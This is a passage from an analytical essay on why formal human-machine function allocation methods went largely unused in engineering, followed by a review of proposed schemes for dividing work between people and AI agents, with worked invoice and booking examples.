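| US defence projects up to 1980 | Probably true of orderly allocation across a whole system | Project files containing such an allocation, dated before the main equipment choices |
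| Aviation and spaceflight in the early 1980s | Plausible, but the support is one workshop's judgement | Cockpit design records from aircraft makers |
| Military projects in NATO countries, about 1988 to 1997 | Probably true of the elaborate methods, doubtful for simple lists and rough judgements | A count of projects and the techniques each one used |
| US Navy ships around 2003 | Varies by programme, with one strong user among four | Later records from the three programmes that the Navy had not cancelled |
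| Manufacturing | Unproven either way | A survey of factories that had recently automated |
| US nuclear plants under the regulator's review guidance | False for documented allocation, unknown for any particular method | Records of assignments that changed because of the analysis |

The grade for manufacturing is the least certain, although researchers wrote several methods for it. The ten designers worked on invented scenarios, and most applications of KOMPASS come from the people who developed or adapted it. Nobody seems to have surveyed an ordinary sample of factories about how they allocated functions.

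The 2013 article *Function allocation in complex systems* was still arguing that allocation should be an explicit stage early in development. This offers a little support for the claim across industries, since there would be less reason to argue for such a stage if most teams already had one. The evidence is weak, however, because researchers often recommend their own subject even to people who already know about it.

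All of these grades depend heavily on what people published. Suppose that 20 out of 200 defence projects had used a formal method, and that each of the 20 had a 5% chance of appearing in the literature. The chance that none would appear is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a thorough search could easily find no cases even if one project in ten had used a method. If 100 of the 200 had used one, the chance of finding nothing would fall to about 0.6%. The defence study is therefore good evidence against widespread use but not against occasional use, and a lower chance of publication would weaken it further.

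Defence design records are probably hard to find, because contractors have commercial reasons to keep them private and some will be secret. Reactor designers, by contrast, have to submit an account of their allocation to a regulator, and much of what they submit is public. This difference in disclosure may explain part of the apparent difference in how far the two industries used these methods.

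## Why the methods were not used

Price and Pulliam blamed the absence of a recognised method for the lack of orderly allocation in defence projects. That may explain the record before 1983, but it explains much less of what came afterwards, because the US nuclear regulator had by then published a full method. Six years later, Knee and Schryver mentioned no plant that had used it. Other writers have blamed missing data, late timing, the way companies organise design, the allocation question itself and the effort the methods require, and these explanations imply very different remedies.

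### Missing data

The argument from missing data runs roughly like this:

1. To compare a person with a machine that nobody has built yet, a designer has to predict how well the person will perform.
2. A sound prediction needs measurements of people doing similar work in similar conditions.
3. For mental work, such as diagnosing a fault, hardly any such measurements exist.
4. The designer therefore has to guess, and a formal method adds steps without adding knowledge.

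Price and Pulliam found that most methods helped with psychomotor tasks, in which a person senses something and responds with a movement, but not with the cognitive tasks central to nuclear and aerospace work. The reference data that Pulliam and colleagues attached to the 1983 report also favors psychomotor tasks, with figures on strength, reaction times, manual data entry speed and the effects of cold and noise. A waterworks team could look up how fast an operator can key in a reading, but not how often an operator would correctly trace an odd smell to a farm upstream.

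If this explanation is right, the remedy is more research on human performance. But Price wrote in 1985 that the methods needed large amounts of data fitted to the specific conditions of each new design, and that "such data do not now exist, and they probably never will". Jamieson and Skraaning quoted this and agreed with it more than thirty years later in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. The task is so large because the data must fit each design. For example, 20 mental tasks, three crew sizes, four types of display and two standards of training give 480 combinations to measure, and one new type of display adds 120.

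Jamieson and Skraaning mainly discuss levels of automation, the steps on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic control. Researchers hoped that the level would predict how well people perform. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this, but only four had participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the results of those four alongside those of their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full simulator. Of the 15 correlations between the level of automation and measures of performance, workload or awareness, 12 were zero. Two of the other three concerned routine performance of the main task, and they had opposite signs.

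Some of those zeros may come from experiments too small to detect a real effect of automation, because the analysis ranked conditions as different only when the difference was statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. Their table is good evidence that nobody can yet predict performance in complex work from the level of automation, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated.

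Missing data also can't explain why designers avoided methods that rely on judgement. The 1983 report includes a way to score allocations, but its procedure leaves the allocation decisions to the team's judgement, and a checklist needs no measurements. Poor data doesn't usually stop engineers from estimating costs and schedules.

### Equipment choices that come first

A second explanation is that functions have already been allocated by the time anyone applies a method. Choosing equipment assigns functions to people and machines, whether or not the buyer thinks of it that way. Price and Pulliam wrote that hardware or software can fix an allocation during design and permanently limit the system's usability. They had repeatedly seen operators and pilots defeat their automated systems to take manual control, which suggests that some of them disagreed with the allocation and had no better way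 to change it.

The 1983 report shows how starting late limits what a method assesses. For a new design, Pulliam and colleagues put each proposed allocation through six tests. For an existing control room, they drop three of these tests, including the ones on cost and job satisfaction. The remaining tests check whether people can meet the performance requirements and whether they have enough cognitive support. A team reviewing a finished plant can therefore learn whether the operators are able to do their jobs, but not whether the jobs are satisfying.

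Starting earlier makes the design easier to change, but the team has little idea how it will work. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation*, a critical review, recommends allocating functions before anyone creates the technologies and interfaces, while a team can still consider the main trade-offs. It also notes that many important attributes of an allocation may appear only in detailed simulation or actual operation. A team that waits for this information has less freedom to use it. Cheap simulations can provide some of it earlier, but someone has to fund them before the project has produced much.

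The behaviour of the ten designers who settled on a technology early is good support for the timing explanation, as is the Navy's estimate that early decisions fix most of a ship's lifetime cost. But the explanation doesn't tell us why companies didn't move allocation earlier, when defence regulations already placed it in the design cycle.

### A decision without an owner

One possible reason is that nobody was responsible for the decision. Control engineers choose the equipment, human factors specialists study the operators, and managers set the budget and the size of the crew. Allocation depends on all of them, so each can reasonably assume that it is somebody else's job. Price and Pulliam recommended a team with at least one experienced human factors engineer and one control engineer, which suggests that such teams were not already normal.

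Poor records made this worse. Engineering relies on what Price and Pulliam call an institutional memory of past successes and failures, and they wanted the same for allocation. A bridge designer can study bridges that fell down, but someone deciding whether an operator or a machine should control a valve had no record of how earlier decisions had turned out. The operators knew, but they worked for the customer and might discover a fault years after the design team had moved on to other projects.

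Designers of older technologies could manage without such records. Pulliam and colleagues point out that these technologies developed slowly, with time for many cycles of experiment, and that people can adapt enough to make up for some neglect by designers. A company that builds one large plant every ten years has far fewer chances to learn by experiment.

If the methods went unused because no one was responsible for allocation, a company or regulator can fix that by making someone responsible and requiring a record. Nuclear regulators did this, and the documents were produced. According to Dickerson and colleagues, a draft rule of October 2024 would extend the approach to advanced US reactors by requiring applicants to submit allocation documents. These would cover functions that neither a person nor a machine actively performs, such as cooling by water that circulates naturally.

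The defence regulations also required allocation, apparently without the same result. A likely difference is that a reactor company needs the regulator's approval, and the regulator's staff read the documents. This suggests that an owner needs some power to hold up the project, but it doesn't show that the reactors with documents have better allocations.

### Whether "who does what" is the right question

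Robert Fuld, the critic with experience of nuclear design, blamed the idea of formal allocation itself. His article "The Fiction of Function Allocation" appeared in 1993 in the first issue of the magazine *Ergonomics in Design*. According to *The Future of Function Allocation* (Hancock and Scallen, 1996), Fuld argued from his own experience that formal allocation was a problematic and frustrating way to pursue practical design, although major textbooks still championed it. Hancock and Scallen were not surprised by the criticism but worried that nobody had responded to it. They remarked that if silence means acceptance, the field seemed to agree with Fuld that function allocation had failed. Silence could also mean that few users of the textbooks cared enough to defend them.

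In his 2000 sequel, Fuld concluded that function allocation is a useful theory but not a practical method. A theory might explain very well why autopilots hold an aircraft's altitude while pilots decide whether to divert, yet not help an engineer on a deadline decide which alarms the next cockpit will silence automatically. Fuld's experience is good evidence that a capable practitioner could find the methods frustrating. On its own, it can't show whether the cause was the idea, the missing data or a late start, since all three would feel much the same to someone working on the project.

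Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, give a reason to blame the idea. (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Their argument has three steps:

1. Comparing strengths makes sense only if a designer can move a function from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the work as it was.
2. Automation changes the rest of the work, because people adapt their skills and routines to it.
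3. The strengths that the designer compared beforehand therefore don't describe the system that results, and a more precise comparison would have the same fault.

Suppose the waterworks automates the recording of sensor readings, which the decision matrix clearly assigns to the machine. Operators used to take the readings while walking around the site. Now they stay in the control room, so nobody passes the tank where the water has started to smell odd. Judging the smell is still the operators' function, and they are as good at it as before, but they no longer have the chance.

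Dekker and Woods would replace "who does what" with "How do we make them get along together?" Christoffersen and Woods (2002) give part of an answer in *How to make automated systems team players*. They say users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily when they need to step in.

Jamieson and Skraaning met similar questions when they helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should handle the exchanges or the whole crew should hear them. Research on levels of automation gave them no useful guidance. They quote Jordan's 1963 view that researchers whose field is stuck despite hard work should suspect its concepts rather than a lack of facts. If Jordan was right, filling in all 480 combinations would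 not have helped, so the wrong-question explanation conflicts directly with the missing-data explanation.

Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, accepts that the critics raise real issues but thinks their solutions could cripple the discipline. De Winter and Dodou report his more practical point, that people who give up a concrete interest in function allocation can't expect engineers to take them seriously. A team may have excellent ideas about how operators and automation should work together, but it still has to decide which valves to order with motors.

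Lintern's point is hard to dispute, and designers can accept much of Dekker and Woods's argument without dropping the question if they include the changes in the comparison. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* offers engineers a template for adding the work of supervising a machine to their model of the system. *Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* counts the teamwork that an allocation creates, and requires each person or machine to be capable of its whole set of functions. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) describes a 2019 review in which Roth and colleagues concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between options.

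At the waterworks, taking readings by hand might use three hours of each shift. If checking the automatic sensors takes an hour and a shorter walk around the tanks takes half an hour, automation saves 1.5 hours, half of what a simple substitution would suggest. The team can make this calculation only for changes it can foresee. It cannot enter a figure for the smell if it hasn't realised that operators noticed it on the old walk. Dekker and Woods's criticism is therefore convincing for methods that compare only strengths, but less so for methods that compare whole arrangements and try them out.

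Their argument also explains non-use only among designers who tried the methods and found them misleading. Jamieson and Skraaning describe two groups that tried a formal concept. Several airlines started with rigid definitions of levels of automation but dropped them after using them, because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't form a single scale. In oil drilling, a technical group considered such levels over five or six meetings. When a speaker asked a 2014 workshop whether anyone was finding them useful, nobody said yes. Both cases concern levels of automation rather than a full allocation method. Jamieson and Skraaning, as critics, had reason to pick them, though they acknowledge that the carmakers' standards body SAE adopted a scale of this kind for driving.

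### Too much work for the benefit

The remaining explanation is that the methods took more effort than they seemed to be worth. In the 1983 procedure, Pulliam and colleagues divide the step of proposing an allocation into 19 smaller steps, followed by the six tests. The design team can skip the later steps for functions with an obvious answer, but it repeats the process as the design develops.

As an invented example, suppose the waterworks has 60 functions. Two people spend three hours on each function and go through the list twice, which takes 720 person-hours. At £60 an hour, the analysis costs £43,200. If it changes the allocation of six functions, each change has cost £7,200. The expense is worthwhile if one of the changes prevents a poisoning, but not if all six concern who switches on a pump, and the manager has to approve it before knowing what the analysis will change.

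The quantitative methods can be harder still to use. De Winter and Dodou complain that several need complicated calculations even for simple tasks, and that researchers have tested many of the newer models only in laboratories. One of their examples is a system by Wu and colleagues (2008) that decides how long to delay messages to a driver. It models the driver's mind as a network of queues and calculates workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. The system gives a precise delay, but de Winter and Dodou doubt that the result would hold outside the laboratory. A designer with a different problem would also have to build another model.

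If effort is the obstacle, the remedy is a shorter method, or one that a team uses only where a mistake would be serious and the answer isn't obvious. Better evidence of the benefit would also help. A manager would find the £43,200 much easier to approve if they knew that such an analysis usually prevented one expensive redesign.

### The Fitts list as a theory

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list by treating Fuld's verdict that it is a theory as praise, arguing that science exists to develop theories. The list's central claim is that a function gets automated if a machine does it better than people, and that otherwise automating it makes no sense.

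De Winter and Dodou assess the Fitts list against six criteria for scientific theories. Four of these are plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, understandable parts and simplicity. A false theory could do well on all four, so the other two matter more here. They are whether the list describes existing systems well and whether it holds for new cases. On existing systems, de Winter and Dodou point out that machines usually collect data and handle automatic control, while people diagnose, plan and decide. On new cases, they cite the 1951 forecast that people would have intensive duties in air traffic control for a good many years, which still held sixty years later.

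That forecast was a real prediction, though not a very risky one. The description of existing systems is more doubtful as evidence. An observer who sees software logging a plant's readings and concludes that machines must be better at logging has only described how the plant allocates that function. To test the theory, somebody has to judge whether people or machines are better at a function before the designers allocate it.

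Another difficulty is that De Winter and Dodou include economic utility among the things that the list does not model, but also count cost as part of the performance that drives automation. Suppose a company replaces skilled inspectors with a cheaper camera that misses more faults. The theory is hard to refute because this case supports it if cost is part of performance and counts against it otherwise.

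The leftover principle also predicts many of the same allocations, because the routine work that machines do well is often the easiest to automate. But if a machine could do a function worse than a person does, the leftover principle predicts that designers would still automate it, while de Winter and Dodou's theory predicts that they would not. General observations about aircraft, robots and cars don't separate these cases from the ones where both predictions agree.

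Mertes and Jenney's 1974 ranking of air traffic tasks would allow a fairer test. A researcher could check which of those tasks machines had taken over by 2000, and whether the 1974 ranking predicted this better than a ranking by cost or technical difficulty.

Machines have also improved, and de Winter and Dodou concede that the 11 statements may no longer all hold. If the 1951 statements stay fixed, some of the predictions fail. Defenders can avoid this by updating the statements whenever a machine overtakes people, but then the rule predicts very little. The list is therefore mostly a good description of common practice, with some predictive content that nobody has tested rigorously.

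This defence suggests why designers neglected the methods. If they already automate whatever machines do better, a method based on the same rule would not change their decisions. A more elaborate method would be worth the effort only for functions where its result differs from what designers would choose out of habit.

### Which explanation fits best

Three facts help to choose between the explanations. People kept using simple lists, regulated industries kept producing the paperwork, and no well-known controlled comparison shows that a formal method produced a better system.

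The third fact is the least certain, because such a comparison could exist without being widely cited. Papantonopoulos and Salvendy's experiment came close, but it compared designs on paper. Dickerson and colleagues report evidence that operators stay more aware of what is happening when allocations change during operation than when they are fixed, but this evidence compares allocations rather than ways of choosing them. They also call qualitative, quantitative and mixed approaches all effective, which leaves open whether a team using any of them builds a better system than a team using none.

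| Explanation | Simple lists survived | Regulated industries kept the paperwork | No known comparison shows a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Fits well, since a list needs no new measurements | Fits loosely, since a team can document a judgement | Fits loosely, since good measures of success may be missing too |
| Late timing | Fits loosely, since a late list is as powerless as a late matrix | Fits if the documents record choices already made | Says little either way |
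| No owner | Says little either way | Fits well, since the regulator made someone responsible | Fits, since nobody had a reason to pay for the comparison |
| Wrong question | Fits badly, since lists ask the question in its crudest form | Fits badly, since the regulator asks it too | Fits, since there would be little benefit to find |
| Too much work | Fits well, since a list takes minutes | Fits well, since a licence is worth the effort | Fits, since managers had no proof that the effort pays |

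The effort explanation fits best, and the ownership explanation fits almost as well. Effort also fits the US Navy's destroyer programme, where a demand for a much smaller crew gave the team a strong financial reason to analyse who did what. Missing data and late timing probably matter partly because they raise the effort or reduce the benefit. A team without data has to work harder for a less reliable answer, and even a reliable answer can change little after the equipment is chosen.

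The explanation that the methods took too much work may be too easy to accept, because almost any neglected method can be described that way after the fact. Evidence against it would be designers ignoring a one-page method that they received early, from someone with the authority to act on the result. That would suggest that the method addressed the wrong question, or that its benefit was too small to justify even an hour's work.

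The wrong-question explanation does worst in the table because designers kept asking the question "who does what?" in its simplest form. This weakens it only as an explanation of designers' behaviour. Dekker and Woods may still be right about the methods' faults, even if most designers neglected the methods because they took too long.

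## Allocation schemes proposed for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a database, an email account or a payment system, to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. A company that installs one has to decide which parts of the work to give it, much as control room designers decide what to automate. Researchers and at least one government have recently proposed schemes for making this decision. Some are mathematical models that give an answer for each task, and others are frameworks that a company works through.

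### Comparing utilities

Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues (2025), in *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation*, put the comparison principle into mathematical form. Each task has a number θ between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to automate, with data entry near 0 and strategic planning near 1. The utility u_H(θ) measures how good the outcome is if a person does the task, and u_M(θ) measures the same for a machine. Both combine quality, time and cost in one number. In each period, the machine gets every task for which

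u_M(θ) ≥ u_H(θ)

and the person keeps the rest. The person repeats the comparison as machines improve, until another round changes nothing. That stable division of work is the "idempotent equilibrium" (an operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect).

The model makes the strong assumptions that machines never get worse at a task and that a task can move only once, from person to machine. The second assumption rules out a move that one of the model's own rules would allow, in which people take back a task they have become better at. Alpay and colleagues think people are unlikely to reclaim a task while the machine keeps improving. That may be true on average, but a bookkeeper whose agent starts misreading a supplier's new invoice format would want the work back within the week.

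They also assume that, for every task, either the person or the machine can do it. This removes the region of Price's matrix where both are unacceptable, so the model never sends a task back for redesign.

The paper's main conclusion is that people keep a substantial share of the work. In its simplest simulation, the automated share x changes at the rate α(1 − x) − βx, where α is how fast existing work is automated and β is how fast new human work appears. The share settles at α/(α + β). With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, machines end up doing two-thirds of the work and people one-third. But Alpay and colleagues say these values are "not empirically derived", and people's third comes entirely from the assumed supply of new work, not from the comparison of utilities.

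Another version of the model does use the comparison. In it, the hardest task that machines have taken over after t years has difficulty θ = (0.3704 + 0.04336t)/4. The simulation stops in 2045, when θ is about 0.31. If the same formula continued, θ would reach 1 after about 84 years and people would have no tasks left, which is the outcome Jordan's paradox describes.

Alpay and colleagues also claim to prove that the allocation settles in a finite number of steps. Their proof assumes that the machine's share of a fixed amount of work can increase only a finite number of times, but it can keep increasing forever if each increase is half the size of the last. The result still holds for a company with a finite list of tasks.

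### Minimising risk-adjusted cost

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, start from cost. Their model divides a task among all the people and AI agents who could do it, and looks for the division with the lowest total:

Total cost = Σ q(C + λR) + Σ q′(C′ + λR′)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q, q′ | The share of the task that goes to a particular person (q) or AI agent (q′), with all shares adding up to 1 |
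| C, C′ | The cost per unit of time of the person or agent |
| R, R′ | The risk of using the person or agent |
| λ | How heavily the organisation counts risk |

For an AI agent, R′ is a weighted sum of the risks of unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the organisation's reputation. A hospital might give a large weight to breaches of regulations, and a shop might give more weight to damage to its reputation.

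When a manager moves a small share of the task from a person to an agent, the total falls only if C′ + λR′ is less than C + λR. Because the formula is linear, moving another share of the same size lowers the total by the same amount, so the manager should give the agent the whole task. A mixture can be best only if two candidates tie or if something outside the formula requires a mixture, such as a law setting a minimum human share. Under such a law, people get exactly the minimum if every person has a higher C + λR than an available agent.

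This adds risk to the old cost principle, which is an improvement because the scheme can then choose a person over a cheap agent whose mistakes are expensive. But a linear formula can't represent complementarity, where a person and an agent together do better than either alone. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that other cost formulas could favour mixtures of people and agents.

The model also implies that, above some level of skill, a person costs more than a given agent. A person's cost rises with skill and an agent's cost rises with capability. Banerjee and Singh assume that extra capability costs no more than extra skill, partly because a developer can spread the cost of training an AI system over many users. The result also holds the person's risk constant, which means an experienced accountant is assumed to make as many mistakes as a trainee. But companies often pay for experience to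 avoid mistakes. With λ at 1, an accountant who costs £5 an hour more but prevents £8 of errors an hour is cheaper by the model's formula.

As in the comparison model, tasks don't return to people, but here that is a conclusion that holds if the agent's risk-adjusted cost never rises, people's costs stay the same, the organisation's constraints don't change and switching costs nothing. It might not hold if the supplier raised its prices. Banerjee and Singh present their results as conditional and normative, meaning that the results describe what would minimise cost under the assumptions. They leave testing against company data to later research.

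### When a person decides case by case

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, cite Price's 1985 paper as an example of a qualitative way to decide what to automate. They consider their own quantitative approach more suitable for modern AI. They also change the question from what to automate to which agent to build. In their model, a person decides whether to hand each case to an agent and doesn't check the agent's choice afterwards. The designer has to build the agent that gives the best results for the person and agent together.

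The answer depends on which cases the person can tell apart. In this invented example, a traveller and an agent book flights, and the table gives the highest price worth paying. All four cases are equally likely.

| | Quiet week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Personal trip | £100 | £110 |
| Business trip | £140 | £140 |

Only the traveller knows what kind of trip it is, and only the agent knows the state of the market. Whichever of them sets the limit, the loss is the square of the difference between that limit and the right one.

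A designer who wants one agent for all trips would set its limit at the average of each column, £120 in a quiet week and £125 in a busy one. That agent has an average loss of 312.5 on each kind of trip. The traveller does much better alone, with a limit of £105 for personal trips (a loss of 25) and £140 for business trips (no loss), so she never uses the agent. If the designer ignores business trips, the agent can set limits of £100 in a quiet week and £110 in a busy one. The traveller then gives it her personal trips and books the business ones herself, with no loss on either.

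Now suppose a secretary makes the bookings from a form that doesn't show the kind of trip. On his own, he would set £122.50 every time, for an average loss of 318.75. The general agent's average loss is slightly lower, at 312.5, so he hands every booking over to it. He wouldn't use the specialised agent, because its average loss would be 625. The trips, the prices and the agents' information are the same as before, yet the specialised agent, which was better for the traveller, is worse for the secretary.

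This adds a condition to Pulliam and colleagues' advice to split a function whose parts suit different allocations. When a person hands over cases one at a time, a split helps only if that person can tell which part each case belongs to.

Greenwood and colleagues give a larger example with four kinds of case on each side, in which specialising the agent cuts the team's loss from 54.5 to about 5.3. The specialised agent would do worse than the general one if it handled every case alone, with a loss of about 268 compared with 202 for the general agent. A company that buys the agent with the best score on a general test could therefore get the worse teammate.

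Finding the best agent is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no method that finds it quickly in every case. Designers can instead release a general agent, see where people use it, adjust it for those cases and repeat. In simulations with simple, independent features, the results came close to the best possible as the number of features grew. However, the process can also settle on a much worse design. A firm that tries to maximise use of its agent may also reduce the team's performance, which matters if customers pay per use.

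The evidence for the model comes from mathematics and simulation. The model also assumes that people know, for each kind of case, whether they or the agent would do better. Someone with a new agent has to learn this, perhaps by making serious mistakes.

Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a scheme that revises such judgements during the work. Each member of a team scores the others on a "ladder of trust", which covers capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity includes keeping to the team's goals and to legal and ethical limits. If the most suitable member for a function has a low score, the function may go to the next most suitable. They illustrated this with four simulated agents exploring a maze, where the tokens one agent collected were traps for others. The scores rose and fell as intended, but the simulation had no human players, so it can't show whether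 people would trust their teammates in line with the scores.

### Schemes for organisations

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI agents or people. It treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. It lists 11 characteristics of a task for the delegator to consider. Two that the Fitts list lacks are verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, and reversibility, or how far someone can undo it. An agent might do a task as well as a person and still be a poor choice because its work is too hard to check.

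In this framework, the delegator may be an AI agent, and it may delegate to a person. Most of the older methods were designed for people to do the allocating. Tomašev and colleagues note that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns tasks to workers, and that a growing literature links such systems to stress and worse jobs.

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) introduces a Human Agency Scale, from H1 to H5, for how much human involvement a task needs. Between January and May 2025, the study collected US workers' views on automating their own tasks and experts' views on what agents could do. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after considering possible job loss and how much they enjoyed the work.

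The study plots workers' wishes against agents' capability. This resembles Price's decision space, with workers' wishes in place of human performance. Price used workers' preferences mainly to settle close cases, whereas the study considers them for every task. The capability ratings are from early 2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

Singapore's government launched a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI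 Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The first dimension comes closest to function allocation, because a company that bars its agent from the payment system, for example, also decides that people or other software will make the payments.

| Scheme | Who allocates | When | On what data | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent equilibrium | The person whose work it is | Every period, in one direction | Utility of each task for person and machine | Simulation with illustrative values |
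| Substitution principle | The organisation | When relative costs change | Costs, risks and the weight given to risk | Mathematical results |
| Algorithmic delegates | The user, with an agent that a designer has tuned | Case by case | What the user can see, and past results | Mathematical results and simulation |
| Ladder of trust | The team's members, by negotiation | During the work | Trust scores | Simulation of four agents |
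| Intelligent delegation | Any delegator, human or AI | Before and during the work | Task characteristics, capability and trust | Presented as a proposal |
| Human Agency Scale | Nobody directly, though employers could use the ratings | Before deployment | Workers' and experts' ratings | Survey, with no allocation put into practice |
| Singapore's framework | The company deploying the agent | In advance, with controls while it runs | The company's assessment of risks | Company case studies |

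Singapore's framework is the only one of these with accounts from real deployments. An update in May 2026 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The case studies are better evidence that companies can follow the advice than that it improves allocations, because a company whose project had failed would have little reason to volunteer it.

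### Five functions of an invoice agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle supplier invoices. The work has five functions: reading each invoice, matching it to the purchase order and delivery note, resolving any mismatch, approving the invoice and paying it. The figures below are invented. Staff time costs £30 an hour, λ is 1, and risk is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. The agent's total for approval includes another £2 for compliance, because auditors would do extra checks if no named person had approved the invoice.

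| Function | Correct: person / agent | Direct cost: person / agent | Cost of an error | Total: person / agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 98% / 99% | £1.00 / £0.05 | £5 | £1.10 / £0.10 |
| Matching | 97% / 99% | £1.50 / £0.05 | £10 | £1.80 / £0.15 |
| Resolving a mismatch | 90% / 80% | £12.00 / £0.50 | £40 | £16.00 / £8.50 |
| Approving | 98% / 99% | £1.00 / £0.05 | £50 | £2.00 / £2.55 |
| Paying | 99.8% / 99.9% | £0.50 / £0.05 | £200 | £0.90 / £0.25 |

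The comparison rule here uses only the percentage correct. If the company measured utility in pounds and included every cost, the comparison rule would give the same results as the cost rule. The last column applies KOMPASS's four criteria for human-machine interaction, which concern how well people can understand and control the process.

| Function | Comparison rule | Cost rule | KOMPASS interaction criteria |
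|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Agent | Agent | Agent, showing where on the invoice it found each figure |
| Matching | Agent | Agent | Agent, with staff deciding how large a difference counts as a mismatch |
| Resolving a mismatch | Person | Agent | Agent collects the documents and proposes an answer, and a person decides |
| Approving | Agent | Person | Person, at any time before the due date, with the agent's evidence and doubts on screen |
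| Paying | Agent | Agent | Agent, after a delay in which staff can stop the payment |

The comparison and cost rules give different results for mismatches because a person takes 24 minutes over each one. The person's greater accuracy saves £4 in errors, but the direct costs are £11.50 higher. If a wrong answer cost more than £115, perhaps because suppliers started refusing orders, the cost rule would also assign mismatches to the person.

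Neither rule covers the arrangement in the KOMPASS column. With the documents and a proposed answer ready, a person might need only 8 minutes and get 92% right. Each mismatch would then cost £4 for the person, £0.50 for the agent and £3.20 in errors, a total of £7.70, which is less than either working alone. If the person took 10 minutes, the total would be £8.70 and the agent alone would be slightly cheaper. To compare this option, the company would have to add it as a separate candidate with its own cost. Changing the shares in Banerjee and Singh's formula wouldn't produce it, because an even split of the work would cost £12.25, the average of £16.00 for the person alone and £8.50 for the agent alone.

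The company could also divide the mismatches by type. Suppose half are rounding differences, where the agent is right 99% of the time, and half are disputes, where it is right only 61% of the time. People get 90% of each type right. If staff can see the type before deciding who handles it, they can give the agent the rounding differences and keep the disputes, and 94.5% of all the answers will be right. If the screen shows only "mismatch", they have to hand over both types or neither.

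The figures for approval depend on who does the earlier work. Approval goes to the agent under the comparison rule because of its 1% advantage in accuracy, but to the person under the cost rule because of the compliance cost. Suppose the company measured the person's 98% accuracy when approvers also read and matched the invoices themselves. Once the agent does that work, approvers know less about each invoice and may miss more. If their error rate rises from 2% to above 3.1%, the person's total cost exceeds £2.55 and approval goes to the agent under the cost rule as well. Giving the agent reading and matching would then have changed the result for approval, although the company assessed each function separately.

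In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) consider a person's approval substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise the approval may be ceremonial, and the approver may take the blame for something they couldn't control. The framework is for scientific work, but the test also suits invoices. At £1 per invoice, the approver in this example has two minutes, which may be enough for a routine order but not for one with a disputed delivery. A company that wants substantive approval would therefore have to allow more time for the doubtful cases.

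All three columns give payment to the agent, but the cost rule uses an average error cost, which can hide rare, large losses. An average of £200 could mean that every error loses £200, or that one error in 50 sends £10,000 to a fraudster's bank account and the others cost nothing. The cost rule treats these the same, although a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. Zheng and colleagues separate who performs an activity from who has the authority to let it go ahead. The company could use that distinction to let the agent send every payment, but require a person to authorise any payment to a new or changed bank account.

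## What the record predicts for AI agents

The record of the older methods suggests five predictions about allocation schemes for AI agents. Each is an inference by analogy, and assumes that whatever kept the designers of ships and control rooms from using formal methods will also affect companies that install agents. The table gives the mechanism behind each prediction and an observation that would refute it. A tier list sorts work into a few classes, such as "agent alone", "agent proposes and a person approves" and "person only".

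| Prediction | Mechanism in the older record | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Written schemes will seldom decide what agents do, because technical feasibility and product defaults will | Designers settled on a technology early, and the equipment then fixed most of the allocation | Most companies in a broad sample set permissions from a scheme they wrote first, even where it conflicts with the product's defaults |
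| Short tier lists will outlast detailed scores | A list takes minutes to use, while the elaborate methods took more work than they seemed worth | By 2030, more companies set permissions with detailed scores than with tier lists |
| People will end up with review and exceptions | Under the leftover principle, designers automated what they could and people supervised the result | People who work with agents spend most of that time on something else, such as setting goals or doing original work |
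| Schemes will persist where an auditor or regulator asks for them, often as records made afterwards | Reactor companies documented their allocations because they needed a licence | Companies without an outside reader keep schemes up to date just as often, or most audited schemes predate the permissions they describe |
| Suitability scores will stay uncalibrated unless someone measures outcomes | Teams guessed at performance and rarely learned how their allocations had turned out | Scores that nobody has checked against results turn out to predict success rates well |

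The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from agents in real use, but it covers a narrow range of them. Much of it concerns software engineering. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, produced a lot of the evidence by studying its own customers and staff.

### Workflows, defaults and written schemes

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 deployed systems, some of them pilots (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). In 16 of the 20 case studies, the developers had fixed the sequence of steps in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of the agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and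 47% for fewer than five.

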